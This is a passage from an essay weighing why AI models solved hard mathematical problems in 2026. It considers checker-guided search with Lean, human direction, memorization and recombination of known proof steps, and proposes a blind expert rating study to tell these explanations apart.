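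One possible explanation for success on harder problems is that the system searches with the help of a checker. Suppose a model chooses a valid next step nine times in ten. On its own, it would write a valid 100-step proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If a checker immediately rejects every invalid step and the model tries again, it needs only about 111 tries to write 100 valid steps. Melanie Mitchell and Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the strongest systems work partly because ordinary software guides and verifies the model's output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on the proof checker Lean.

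A proof checker such as Lean can verify that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards the theorem. This is where InstructGPT went wrong on PrOntoQA, where its steps were usually valid but often useless. Choosing useful steps is most of the difficulty in a long proof, and a system that uses Lean still has to do it. Using a checker therefore weakens the evidence that a model is careful more than it weakens the evidence that the model can plan.

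Bubeck denies that OpenAI's model used even an outside checker such as Lean on the unit distance problem. He told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons "like a human would", and that humans don't use Lean when they reason. If he is right, an outside checker can't explain the result, though checkers may have played a part in the model's training. But a correct proof is poor evidence that the model reasons like a human, just as strong play is poor evidence that a chess program does. The released account of the model's reasoning is not much better evidence, because people rewrote it before publication.

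Human direction is another possible explanation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. A person with the right idea may have ruled out most of the bad options before the model began to search. This resembles the system by Kartáč and colleagues, in which a small model looked good at logic because a theorem prover handled the logic. Human direction is a weaker explanation for the October manuscripts, since Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model mostly received a single prompt for each problem.

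| Could this explain the result? | Unit distance problem | October manuscripts | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memorized solution | No | Perhaps for a few obscure problems | No |
| A lucky guess | No | No | No |
| Search against an outside checker | No, if Bubeck is right | In part | In part |
| Human direction | Probably not | Hardly | In part |
| Recombining known steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

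Sceptics now rely on the last row. Millière and Buckner describe a view on which language models interpolate, meaning that they do well on problems similar to their training examples, but fail when they have to extrapolate beyond them. Solving an open problem may not require extrapolation, because "open" only means that nobody has solved it. The methods needed may all be in the literature, perhaps in fields whose specialists seldom talk to each other, and a system trained on all of that literature is well placed to combine them. Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval allows for this, because combining pieces of old solutions can produce a new one.

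Asked about the unit distance problem, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine, "We are in wondrous times", and objected only to hasty explanations of why the models work. His objection is reasonable, but the mathematical results of 2026 make it harder to believe that the models reuse large pieces of old proofs. Reusing pieces as small as single inferences is compatible with reasoning.

The October release could help decide between these possibilities. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians who advise OpenAI as calling it "the beginning, not the completion". Experts could rate how close each of the 4,000 problems was to known solutions, without knowing which ones the model had solved, and then compare the ratings with its successes. A sharp fall in success on the more distant problems would favour retrieval of large pieces, but a gentle fall would not, especially if human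 mathematicians show a similar decline on the same problems. This comparison requires a record of the problems on which the model made no progress as well as those it solved.
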